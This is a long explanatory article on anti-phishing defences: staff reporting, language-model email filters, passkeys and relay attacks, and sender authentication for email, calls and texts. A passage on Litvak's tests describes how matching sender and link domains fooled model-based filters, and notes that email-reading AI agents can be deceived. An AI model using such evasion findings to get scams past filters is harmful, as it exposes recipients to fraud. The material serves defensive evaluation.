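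Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same email, between 8 and 25 would report it, with a "high probability" of one report within five minutes. From their figures, that probability works out at between 55% and 92%. Within half an hour, it is above 90% even at the lower reporting rate. Two thirds of the simulated emails carried a warning banner, which may have prompted some of the reports. A real phishing email that the first filter missed would have no banner.

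Lain and colleagues say that 68% of employees' reports were correct, but this figure seems to include reports of the company's own simulated emails. Of the 7,191 other emails that employees reported, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam, which leaves 1,289 (18%) that were malicious.

That is still a good result, because malicious emails make up a small share of the mail people receive. Over 15 months, there was one mistaken report of a harmless email for every six employees. The second filter handled most reports automatically, and IT staff decided only 689 cases, about 1.5 a day. They changed the filter's classification in 50 cases, or 7%. If the filter was wrong equally often in the cases nobody checked, it made about 470 more mistakes, but that estimate may be too high because staff probably checked the hardest cases.

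Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the trial. In the last five months, they made 918 reports of real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 campaigns totalling 28,830 emails. A few reports can therefore help identify many more phishing emails, but the trial did not measure how many of them the company could have removed before someone clicked.

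### Why one alert person can be enough

One report is enough to raise the alarm, whereas avoiding clicks keeps an attacker out only if every recipient does it. In the 15-month trial, employees reported 9.4% of the simulated emails. If each of 100 recipients has a 9.4% chance of reporting an email, at least one report is practically certain, even though, on average, more than 90 of them won't report it. The same arithmetic makes at least one click almost inevitable.

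Staff reporting helps much less when an attack has few targets. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one report falls to 63%. With a single recipient it is 9.4%, and there are no other inboxes to protect. Personalised AI emails make reporting less useful even in a large attack, because one reported email is less help in finding the others.

A report can also come too late to help the first victim. For each combination of email and training group, Rozema and Davis checked whether the first report came before the first click. According to their abstract, it did in 36% to 55% of the combinations.

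Their detailed results don't quite match this range. The overall figure is 52.9%, with 66.7% for the untrained group, 75% for people who had only watched lectures and 28.6% for those who had also done exercises. These percentages fit a total of 17 combinations (4 of 6, 3 of 4 and 2 of 7). With so few, the true overall share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%, and the figures can't show that the exercises did any harm.

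We should expect a result of about half at this company, because almost as many people reported the emails as clicked on them. If reports and clicks arrive equally fast, the chance that a report comes first equals the share of all responses that are reports. The table applies this calculation to three organisations. The rates are shares of emails sent, except at the university, where they are shares of emails delivered.

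| Organisation | Clicked | Reported | Expected chance that a report comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, Lain and colleagues | 5.7% | 9.4% | 62% |
| Financial technology company, Rozema and Davis | 10.4% | 9.6% | 48% |
| Research university, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* | 12.5% | 5.6% | 31% |

The large company's warning banners kept clicks down, which improved its figure. The university's figure is probably too high, because some employees clicked on an email and then reported it.

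When a report did come before the first click at the financial technology company, it typically came about 30 minutes before. Rozema and Davis conclude that removal of the email would have to be automatic to prevent that click. A team that has to read the report, make a decision and search the mailboxes could easily use up the half hour, especially at night. Slower removal would still protect everyone who hadn't yet opened the email.

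### What AI filters catch and what they block

Filters don't depend on an employee noticing anything, and language models can now analyse an email's meaning as well as check its sender and links. But in a survey described in Sataua's *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (2026), 44% of security professionals said that an AI-driven phishing attack had got past their defences in the previous year. The figure doesn't show how many attacks the defences stopped, or how the respondents knew that AI was involved.

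In 2024, Heiding and colleagues also tested language models as filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 353 of 363 phishing emails (97%) and flagged none of the 18 genuine ones. GPT-4o caught about 26% and flagged two of the genuine emails. Claude caught every phishing email written by AI or human experts, and the ten it missed were all ordinary ones from online databases.

The test used only 18 genuine emails, too few to show that false alarms are rare. There were none, but the true rate could still be as high as 15%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 genuine emails with no false alarms. Most of the phishing emails also came from the researchers' own software, so they may have shared features that a real attacker's emails would lack. Qu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing*, note that detectors with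 up to 99% accuracy in published tests often do worse on real mail.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Screening 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9, so screening email for an employee who receives 5,000 a year would cost $15 to $45 annually.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested false alarms far more thoroughly. Eleven models judged 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 genuine ones under ten sets of standing instructions. The first three rows of the table are averages across all the models. Discrimination (d′) and the response criterion (c) are calculated from the published rates.

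| Instructions | Phishing caught | Genuine emails blocked | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 93% | 57% | 1.30 | −0.83 |
| Balance security and convenience | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Put efficiency first | 45% | 26% | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Check that sender and link match (GPT-4o-mini only) | 93.7% | 3.8% | 3.30 | 0.12 |

Telling the models to be careful had much the same effect as frightening people in a training course. The models caught more phishing, but mostly because they flagged more messages of every kind. Giving them a specific check worked far better. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, compared the domain of the sender's address (the part that identifies the organisation) with the domain of the link.

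Even a false-alarm rate of 3.8% would block 190 genuine emails a year for someone who receives 5,000. The same model would be more useful as a second filter on emails that employees have already reported, because a modest amount of human judgement raises the share of scams among the emails it checks. If 1 email in 1,000 is a scam, only about 2% of the emails the model blocks in an ordinary inbox would be scams. In the 15-month trial, 18% of reported emails were malicious. At that rate, about 84% of the reported emails the model flagged would be malicious. The true share would be lower, because genuine emails that people report tend to look suspicious to software as well.

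### When attackers adapt

The check on sender and link worked partly because the sender's domain matched the link's in 98.4% of the genuine test emails. But colleagues often share documents or meeting links hosted by another company. When Litvak tried 100 genuine emails of this kind, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and another model, Grok 4.1, blocked 89%.

Attackers can also make the domains match by using one they own for both. When the models used this check on 73 phishing emails that did this, they caught an average of 43%, down from 85%. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 99% to 30%. With only minimal instructions, the models caught 81% of the same emails, so the check created much of the weakness. In their explanations, the models often cited the matching domains as evidence that the email was genuine.

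Litvak then told the models to stay suspicious even when the domains matched. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate for these emails rose back to 77%, with 8% of genuine emails blocked. Other models blocked too many genuine emails, including one that blocked 80%. In a further test, three models each let through between seven and nine of ten especially difficult emails. Litvak had chosen the ten emails that had already fooled the same three models, so the result is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

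These were mostly fast, cheap models, and stronger ones would probably do better. But no model can determine from the text alone who owns an unfamiliar domain or whether the recipient really has a meeting with the sender. Litvak recommends giving filters outside information, such as the domain's registration date and the contents of the linked page.

The linked page matters because a dangerous email may ask for nothing sensitive. It can invite someone to read meeting notes, with a link to a page that asks for their password. Some scams have no link, such as an email telling an accounts department that a supplier has changed banks. Every phishing email in Litvak's test contained a real malicious link, so the results don't show how well the models would catch a false invoice. A filter could help more with such scams if it compared the new bank details with those on earlier invoices.

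Software that looks for scams in phone calls and text messages has the same trade-off and less time to decide. Anyone testing it should report how many genuine calls it interrupts as well as how many scams it detects, and should include scams that unfold slowly, because the general-purpose content filters described earlier missed most romance-baiting conversations. AI agents that read email and make purchases for people can also be deceived. The models in Litvak's test let through more than half of the phishing emails when told to put efficiency first.

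### Training people to report

Employees don't need to be sure that an email is a scam before they report it. *When technology is not enough* (2025), a study of an industrial organisation, found in interviews that staff typically used the reporting button when they were confident that an email was phishing. Training should encourage them to use it when in doubt. Mistakenly reporting a genuine email, unlike deleting one, wastes only a few seconds if the employee gets a quick answer and keeps access to the email.

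Employees should also learn to report an email after they have fallen for it. In the 15-month trial, only 6% of those who took a dangerous action and saw no training page reported the email straight afterwards. A prompt report can give the security team time to change a stolen password before the attacker uses it. People are less likely to report a mistake if they expect punishment.

The reporting system may matter more than the lesson. Staff in the interviews liked one-click reporting. Lain and colleagues found that people who received confirmation of their correct reports later reported more emails than those who heard back only about their mistakes. The groups were not perfectly random, because the researchers moved people who had only ever reported harmless emails into the second group. That probably affected only about 80 of more than 4,000 people, so it is unlikely to explain the whole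 difference. In the later Swiss trial, offering chocolates did not increase reporting.

The ratio of reports to clicks can mislead employers because it can improve even when staff report fewer phishing emails. *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes data from Pistachio, which runs phishing simulations. Reports per click rose from 1.3 after three months to 1.8 after a year, but the number of reports fell by 19% between the sixth and twelfth months. The ratio improved because clicks fell even faster. The organisations at each stage were not all the same. The time until the first report is a better guide to how quickly a team could respond, as long as the employer also counts reports of genuine mail.

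Ordinary training may not improve reporting, since it made no significant difference to reporting at the financial technology company. An employer could test whether more specific training helps by teaching a random half of its teams to report anything doubtful, then sending all the teams the same simulated emails. Doubling the reporting rate from 9.4% would raise the chance of at least one report among ten recipients from 63% to 88%. Among 100 recipients, it would mainly make the first report faster, raising the chance of one within five minutes from about 61% to 85%.

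## Logins that do not depend on spotting a fake site

A colleague's report can come too late for someone who has just typed a password into a fake site, because an attacker can use the password within seconds. Many services therefore also require a one-time code, but a fake site can collect that too. A passkey removes this weakness because the browser and device check the site's address, so the user doesn't have to notice that the site is fake.

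### How a fake site gets past a one-time code

A password works for anyone who has it. One-time codes, sent by text message or shown in an app, are supposed to make a stolen password useless on its own.

In a relay attack, the fake site sits between the victim and the real site. When the victim enters a password, the fake site forwards it to the real site, which then requires a six-digit code as usual. The victim enters the code too, and the fake site forwards it before it expires. The password and code are both correct, and the code contains no information about the page where the victim typed it, so the real site lets the attacker in.

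Approving a prompt on a phone has the same problem. The victim is trying to sign in, expects the prompt and taps "yes".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out its final rules for government logins in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). It defines phishing resistance as protecting login secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in. Codes that people type in by hand don't meet this definition. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise describes every traditional form of two-step login as "inherently phishable" in *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026).

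### A passkey login, step by step

A passkey uses two linked cryptographic keys. The private key makes digital signatures, and the public key can check those signatures but can't make them. The private key can be stored on a phone, a computer or a security key, which is a small device that people plug in or hold against a phone.

1. At registration, the user's device creates a new pair of keys for the site. It stores the private key under the site's domain, such as vodafone.de, and gives the site the public key.
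2. When the user logs in, the site sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it uses only once.
3. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the domain it is actually connected to.
4. The user approves the login with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The device checks this itself and doesn't send it to the site.
5. The device signs the challenge together with the domain.
6. The site checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the domain is its own.

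Suppose the user is on a fake site at vodafon.de. Many of the students tested by Berens and colleagues overlooked misspellings like this, but the browser compares every letter, so it finds no passkey for vodafon.de and stops at step 3.

An attacker might persuade the victim to create a new passkey on the fake site, then forward a challenge from the real one. The victim's device would sign the challenge with the new key and include the fake site's domain, vodafon.de. The real site would reject the signature because it came from an unknown key and was made for the wrong domain. Changing the domain would make the signature invalid, and the attacker couldn't reuse it later because the next challenge will be different. Even a victim who believes everything on the page and follows every instruction gives the attacker nothing that works as a passkey login on the real site.

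This protection can fail if the device has malicious software or the attacker controls the real domain. Temoshok and colleagues also accept a stricter method, called channel binding, which ties the login to one encrypted connection. It works even if an attacker has fraudulently obtained a security certificate in the real site's name. US government identity cards use this method.

### What is known about account takeover

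The best-known figures come from Google and date from 2019. When a sign-in looked suspicious, Google asked for further proof of identity. According to *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* (2019), which quotes the company, text-message codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Prompts on the user's phone stopped 99% and 90%. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, found that questions about things the user should know stopped as few as 10% of hijackings that began with phishing. Google considered security keys the strongest protection against phishing then available, according to Help Net Security's *How effective are login challenges at preventing Google account takeovers?*

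The figure was as high as 96%, even though a fake site can relay a text-message code, probably because most bulk phishers at the time collected passwords and tried them later, when they had no code. It therefore reflects how attackers behaved in 2019. Authsignal, a company that sells login technology, says that relay kits are now replacing older phishing tools. Daily Security Review describes a relay campaign reported by Microsoft that hit 35,000 users in 26 countries.

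Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code, can block over 99% of attacks on accounts, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). But that figure doesn't show how well codes stop relay phishing. More than 97% of those attacks involved guessing passwords, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. Relay phishing made up only 0.24%, according to an NCSC paper that Authsignal quotes, so codes could fail against every relay attack and still block over 99% of the total.

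These percentages also count attempts, and a relay attack is much more likely to succeed than a guess. Suppose, for illustration, that a million attacks include 970,000 guesses and 2,400 relays. If one in 10,000 guesses and one in 20 relays succeed, guessing would lead to 97 break-ins and relays to 120.

None of these figures compares takeovers of similar accounts with and without passkeys. The case for passkeys rests mainly on how the login works. That argument is stronger for passkeys than for a training course, because the protection doesn't depend on what people remember or notice. The NCSC considers large-scale attacks on correctly implemented passkeys unlikely, since attackers can't easily reuse or relay the passkeys.

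### Accounts that still accept a password

Adding a passkey to an account does little against phishing if the account still accepts a password and code, because a fake site can ask for those instead. The table illustrates this for a company with 1,000 employees, 100 of whom would do whatever a relay site asked. The assumed effect of training is a 17% reduction in that number, in line with the San Diego results.

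| Logins the company accepts | Accounts a relay attack could open |
|---|---|
| Password and code | 100 |
| Password and code, after training | 83 |
| Either a passkey or a password and code | Up to 100 |
| Passkey only for 90% of staff, password and code for the rest | About 10 |
| Passkey only | 0 |

Passkeys are now common, but most people who have them still use passwords as well. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, estimates in *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) that 5 billion are in use. In April it surveyed 11,000 adults in ten countries and found that 75% had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts. The survey was online and covered people who regularly log in to services, so the figure for the whole population is probably lower.

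Figures from actual logins are lower. Companies that contributed to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index* (2025) reported that 93% of their accounts could have a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* that customers of the password manager Dashlane used passkeys for 28% of their logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay in the year to June 2026. Dashlane's customers may well use passkeys more than average because they pay attention to their passwords.

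Knowing about passkeys isn't enough to make people switch. In a survey by Yubico, which makes security keys, and the login company Okta, 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys, yet 43% still logged in to work with a password (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*). Few services force people to switch, though Yahoo Japan's owner has announced a deadline of spring 2027.

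### What the US government requires

The NIST rules are mandatory for federal agencies and voluntary for other organisations. The rules set three levels of assurance, with stricter requirements for more sensitive services.

| Level | Phishing-resistant login | Passkeys that sync between devices | Longest time before logging in again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Optional | Allowed | 30 days recommended |
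| 2 | Service must offer it | Allowed | 24 hours recommended |
| 3 | Everyone must use it | Not allowed | 12 hours required |

Agencies must apply at least level 2 when they make personal information available online. They must also require their staff, contractors and partners to use phishing-resistant logins for federal systems. A member of the public using a level 2 service can still choose a password and code, so protection from relay attacks is available to the public but optional.

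Temoshok and colleagues place extra restrictions on codes sent by text message or phone call. An agency that uses them must warn people about the risks, offer an alternative and plan for when the codes are no longer acceptable. The rules also ban voice recognition as a login method, which is sensible now that voices are easy to clone.

### Cost, lost devices and people without modern phones

Passkeys can save time. Companies in the Passkey Index reported an average of 8.5 seconds per passkey login, compared with 31.2 seconds for other methods, according to the FIDO Alliance. For someone who logs in once on each of 220 working days, that saves about 1.4 hours a year, more than twice the length of the annual course in San Diego. The NCSC cites Microsoft figures that show a larger difference, with 8 seconds for a passkey and 69 for a password and second factor. But people who choose passkeys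 may be more comfortable with technology, and the figures exclude setup time.

Most recent phones and computers can store passkeys, so many employers need no new equipment. Security keys cost more. If each key costs $30, giving 10,000 staff a key and a spare would cost $600,000. Replacing old software may be harder. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC recommends passkeys for consumers but not yet for business applications, because many organisations have systems that don't support them.

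People who lose a phone can keep its passkeys if a credential manager, such as the ones built into Apple and Android phones, has copied them to their other devices. The account that does the copying needs strong protection, since someone who breaks into it may gain access to many others. Singapore's national login service, Singpass, avoided this risk by tying each passkey to one device, according to Computer Weekly's *Singpass to roll out passkeys in fight against phishing scams* (2026). However, a user who loses that device needs another way to log in.

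A safer login can leave people out, as Singpass did when it started with iPhones only. Older logins exclude people too. In a Google experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when asked to prove their identity, and 34% couldn't remember their secondary email address. Doerfler and colleagues found that 52% of legitimate users failed to sign in when challenged, though 97% soon got into their accounts.

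A security key can help someone who has a computer but no smartphone, and a PIN can replace a fingerprint or face scan. For services without passkeys, the British government's Stop! Think Fraud campaign recommends two-step verification and a strong password, such as one from a password manager. Password managers usually fill in a password only on the domain where the user saved it. This gives some protection against fake sites, but the user can still copy the password across by hand.

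A service could turn off password login for users who have passkeys on two devices and keep it for everyone else, so people who need passwords could still use them. Jadhav (2026), in *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*, reports that the British government is offering passkeys to more than 23 million users, so turning off passwords for even some of them could protect many people.

### Ways around the login

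If someone loses every device, the service has to let them back in without a passkey. It could use a backup code, an email or a conversation with support staff. A criminal can try the same routes, so an account with a passkey is only as safe as its recovery process. According to The European's *Password hell is ending*, "pressure moves away from the login box and towards the recovery system".

The April 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer seems to have worked this way. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that July that the attackers had impersonated someone, using that person's details, and that their way in also involved a third party. News reports said they had persuaded an IT help desk to reset a password, though Norman did not describe the conversation. The company expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and other savings.

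A convincing call can fool help-desk staff as it can anyone else, and helping locked-out colleagues is their job. Knowing an employee's date of birth or sounding like them is weak evidence of a caller's identity. A better procedure is to call back on a number already in the company's records, and to involve a manager before resetting an account with broad access.

An attacker can also steal a session after the user has logged in. The site gives the browser a secret token so the user doesn't have to sign in again for every page. A relay site can't get this token through a passkey login, because the login fails, but malicious software on the user's computer may be able to copy it. Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen token works, but they make users log in more often.

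Other attacks happen on the real site. A scammer's app may ask for permission to read someone's email, or a scammer may persuade them to enter a code that connects the scammer's device to their account. Microsoft (2025) calls this second method, device code phishing, "the next generation of credential theft". The passkey works correctly in both cases, but the user has given the scammer access. Employers can reduce the risk by limiting which apps staff may approve and by turning off device codes where nobody needs them.

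No login method stops a victim from authorising a payment. The home buyers who wired money to a fraudster were the bank's real customers, so they could have logged in with a passkey and still sent the money. The same applies to people who put their savings into fake investments, the costliest type of scam in the FBI's figures.

A passkey on the law firm's mailbox might still have protected the home buyers. If the criminals used a stolen password to get into the mailbox, requiring a passkey could have kept them out. It would have made no difference if they only imitated the firm's email address.

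## Proving who sent or made a message

If a criminal only imitates a law firm's email address, the recipient's software needs to check where the message came from. Several systems now do this, most using the same kind of digital signature as passkeys.

| Channel | What the system vouches for | Who checks | What the recipient sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (SPF, DKIM, DMARC) | The domain in the sender's address | The recipient's email provider | Usually nothing |
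| Calls (STIR/SHAKEN) | The caller's right to use the number | The recipient's phone company | Sometimes a check mark |
| Texts (sender registries) | The sender's right to use a name | Phone companies | The name, or a label such as "Unverified" |
| Images and recordings (C2PA) | Who signed the file and how they say it was made | The app or website showing it | Sometimes an icon with details |
| AI output (watermarks) | That a particular company's model made it | A detector, often run by that company | Usually nothing |

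### Email

A law firm that wants to stop people forging its address can use three standards together. With SPF, it publishes a list of the servers that may send email for its domain. With DKIM, its server signs each email, and the recipient's email provider checks the signature with a public key the firm has published. A criminal could pass both checks using their own domain and still show the reader the law firm's address. DMARC prevents this by requiring the domain in the address the reader sees to match one that passed SPF or DKIM.

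The firm also publishes an instruction on whether providers should deliver email that fails DMARC, send it to spam or reject it. If the firm chooses delivery, it gets reports about forged emails, but those emails may still reach people.

In February 2024 Google began requiring SPF, DKIM and DMARC from anyone sending more than about 5,000 emails a day to Gmail accounts, and later reported that unauthenticated email to Gmail users had fallen by 65%. That drop reflects senders adopting the standards, which scammers can do too. The owner of a lookalike domain such as vodafon.de can set up all three in an afternoon and pass every check, because the email really does come from that domain. Email from a mailbox that criminals have broken into also passes. Authentication forces other scammers to replace the real address with a different one, which helps only if a filter or the reader notices the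 change.

### Phone calls

US phone companies sign calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, explains it in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules. The caller's phone company attaches a signed record containing the caller's number and a grade from A to C. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade when deciding whether to block or label the call. Calls graded A may also show the recipient a green check mark, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

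The table gives figures from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software and collects data from hundreds of phone companies.

| Grade | What the caller's phone company claims | Share of calls received | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified their right to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but hasn't verified their right to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
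| C | It can't vouch for the caller, often because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

Overall, 3.2% of calls were robocalls, so an A only halved the chance that a call was one. TransNexus puts the share of calls that arrived signed at 54.8%, its highest figure yet, though it doesn't explain why the three grades add up to only 47.5%. TNS (2026), which analyses calls for phone companies, found signatures on about 85% of traffic between the seven largest US carriers, but on only about 20% for other carriers. Older equipment that doesn't use internet technology can't carry the signature, so calls that pass through it arrive unsigned.

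Phone companies also give A grades they shouldn't. Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 Democratic primary, voters received robocalls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice. The calls showed the number of a political operative who had no connection with the caller. Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of them an A, relying on its customer's assurance about the numbers. The FCC fined the man behind the calls $6 million, but according to its *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), the government collected no penalties for illegal calls that year.

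It is less clear how common such mistakes are. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. But a phone company that gives a B doesn't claim to have checked the number, so only the A grades were wrong, and the FCC's document doesn't give the share of calls that had an A. Numeracle, a caller-identity company, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls had an A. NCLC (2026), a US consumer group, points out that callers can rent phone numbers. A scammer who rents a number is entitled to display it, so some of those A grades may have been correct.

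The system may still have reduced spoofing (displaying a false number). Large phone companies had to start signing calls by mid-2021. Complaints to the FCC about misleading caller ID fell 46%, from 53,763 in 2020 to 29,180 in 2024, while complaints in the category that covers robocalls and junk faxes fell only 14%. We would expect this pattern if signing made spoofing harder and scammers found other numbers to call from, but the evidence is weak because people can complain about a false number only if they realise it is false.

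The number of robocalls has hardly changed. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) counts 44.5 billion in the first ten months of 2025, slightly more than in the same months of 2024, although the monthly total had been falling since April. The FCC acknowledges in *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) that STIR/SHAKEN doesn't tell people who is calling. It has proposed requiring phones that show a mark for an A grade to show a verified name too. A name would be more useful than a check mark if someone has actually verified it.

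### Text messages in Singapore and Australia

The sender of a text message can often display a name instead of a phone number. In December 2021, scammers in Singapore used the name of OCBC, a large bank, and phones put their texts in the same thread as the bank's real ones. About 790 customers lost a total of S$13.7 million.

Singapore opened a registry of sender names in March 2022. The companies that carry bulk texts block messages that misuse a registered name, according to the home affairs ministry's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Relevance of ScamShield Mobile App*. Since 31 January 2023, organisations have had to register any sender name they use, and phone companies label unregistered names "Likely-SCAM". The ministry had planned to block unregistered names after six months, but later descriptions of the system still mention the label.

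The telecoms regulator, IMDA, reports that cases of scams by text fell 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory. IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023) gives an earlier fall of 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, but this figure is less convincing because the starting point includes the OCBC attack and banks had stopped putting links in their texts before the registry opened. MDDI (2026), the digital ministry, says that scams starting with a text fell by another 65% from 2024 to 2025, and credits new anti-scam measures and enforcement in general.

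Scams by text fell, but total scam cases rose from 13,576 in the first half of 2022 to 22,853 in the first half of 2023 and 26,563 in the first half of 2024, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). They have since fallen to 16,821. The total might have risen faster without the registry, so these figures alone can't show that scammers moved from texts to other channels.

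Better evidence comes from messages that look like texts but travel over the internet, which the registry doesn't cover. Bernama, Malaysia's news agency, reports more than 120 cases in which scammers imitated Singapore's postal service on Apple's iMessage or Google Messages. MHA's *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025) describes the government's November 2025 orders to both companies to stop people from impersonating its agencies on these services. In the first half of 2026, police were still seeing fake courier messages on iMessage, sent from email addresses made of random letters and numbers.

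Singapore dealt with spoofed calls more simply. Since December 2022, phone companies have blocked those that come from abroad but display a Singapore number. Calls from abroad showing the +65 prefix fell from about 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million in the same months of 2023. Blocking these calls requires no signatures and no attention from the person being called, though it can't stop a scammer who uses a local SIM card.

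Australia's register of SMS sender names took effect on 1 July 2026, so it is too early for results. A phone company must check that a customer has a legitimate reason to use a name, such as a matching business name or trademark. It must label unregistered names "Unverified" and can face penalties of up to A$250,000 for each breach. Phones group all unverified messages in one thread, so a reminder from a clinic that hasn't registered may appear next to a fake parcel notice. In *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026), the regulator ACMA says an unverified message may be legitimate. According to the telecoms company 1Stream, the rules don't affect texts from ordinary phone numbers, so scammers can avoid the label by not using a name.

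### What a missing signature is worth

How suspicious an "Unverified" label should make us depends mostly on how many honest senders have registered. Suppose 1% of messages are scams and no scammer can get a signature. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 are unsigned scams. If half of the 9,900 genuine messages are signed, the other 4,950 are unsigned, so the chance that an unsigned message is a scam is 100 out of 5,050, or about 2%.

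This is an application of Bayes' rule. If s is the share of messages that are scams and g is the share of genuine messages that are signed, then:

P(scam, given no signature) = s ÷ [s + (1 − s)(1 − g)]

| Genuine messages that are signed | Unsigned genuine messages | Unsigned scams | Chance that an unsigned message is a scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 100 | 2% |
| 90% | 990 | 100 | 9% |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
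| 99.9% | About 10 | 100 | 91% |

Most of the benefit comes when nearly all genuine messages are signed. Going from no signatures to half only doubles the chance that an unsigned message is a scam, from 1% to 2%, while going from 90% to 99% raises it from 9% to 50%. About 55% of US calls arrive signed, which puts them near the top of the table, so a phone company that blocked every unsigned call today would block mostly genuine ones.

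Real scammers can get signatures, which makes the calculation less favourable. If half the scams were signed along with 99% of genuine messages, an unsigned message would have a 34% chance of being a scam. A signed message would still have a 0.5% chance, half the average for all messages.

If a sender signs everything and people know that it does, they can spot messages impersonating it even when few other senders sign theirs. Singapore's government agencies have sent their texts under the single name "gov.sg" since July 2024, so a text from a supposed tax official under any other name is suspicious, even if many shops haven't registered a sender name. Major banks there now send a notification through their apps when they call a customer. If a bank always does this, a call without a notification is almost certainly fake, even if the caller sounds exactly like the bank manager. This only works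 if customers know to look for the notification.

### Pictures, recordings and AI output

Content Credentials apply the same idea to files. C2PA, a group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, develops the standard. A camera or editing program records how it made or changed a picture, calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs both. If someone alters the picture without signing the change, the fingerprint no longer matches.

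A scammer can delete the record or take a screenshot, which leaves an ordinary unsigned picture. So few pictures in circulation are signed that a missing signature gives no reason for suspicion. Platforms may also fail to show credentials that are present. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube's description of the video told viewers that it wasn't real.

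Signed pictures can be false, too. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for its Z6III camera after a user showed that the camera would sign an image it hadn't taken. A camera that works correctly will also put a valid signature on a photograph of a forged invoice.

Watermarks are hidden patterns that identify AI output. A language model can often choose between several words that would work equally well. Google's SynthID uses a secret key to favour some of these words, in a way readers don't notice, and a detector then checks whether a text contains more of them than chance would explain. The method works poorly on short messages, because they contain too few words to count, and rewriting the text with another model can remove the pattern. Scammers can also avoid watermarks by using a downloaded model, as Czybik and colleagues did for their emails to German university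 staff.

Even if these problems disappeared and every piece of AI output carried a permanent mark, the mark would be a poor way to identify fraud, just as a synthetic voice is. It would show whether the sender used AI, but the victim needs to know whether the sender is lying. A message from an honest supplier who used AI to write in a second language would carry the mark, while one from a scammer who typed every word would not.

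People tend to confuse whether AI wrote a message with whether the message is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK. The label "AI-generated" made people rate a headline as less accurate whether it was true or false, and whether AI or a person had written it. Labelling AI-written text in email programs could similarly make people distrust more legitimate messages, and perhaps trust unlabelled ones too much.

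### Whether people notice and understand the signs

A system that relies on people noticing a missing sign is likely to work poorly. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to log in to their bank's website. The researchers removed the picture that each customer had chosen and that the bank normally showed to prove the site was real. Of the 25 participants using their own accounts, 23 entered their passwords anyway. The study is old, and participants may have felt safe in a laboratory, but these 25 were risking their own bank passwords.

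Visible warnings work better. In *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, Hu and Wang (2018) found that only 9 of 35 email providers showed any warning on email whose sender they couldn't verify. In their phishing experiment, such a warning reduced risky clicks but did not eliminate them, much like the banners in the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues. Software should therefore show a prominent warning when an expected signature is missing, instead of relying on people to notice the absence of a check mark.

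People can also misunderstand the sign. For *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed 595 people in the US and UK social media posts with and without a record of each picture's origin and editing. The record often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it showed that someone had combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest pictures, confusing the reliability of the record with the truth of the picture.

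The same confusion could make Singapore's "Likely-SCAM" label and Australia's "Unverified" label work differently. "Likely-SCAM" is harder to ignore, but it is wrong whenever an honest business has forgotten to register. "Unverified" is more accurate, but people may learn to ignore it if they keep seeing it on genuine messages, such as those from their dentist. A regulator could test this by randomly assigning each phone one of the two labels, then counting how many people open scam links and how many miss genuine appointments.

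### Proving that an account belongs to a person

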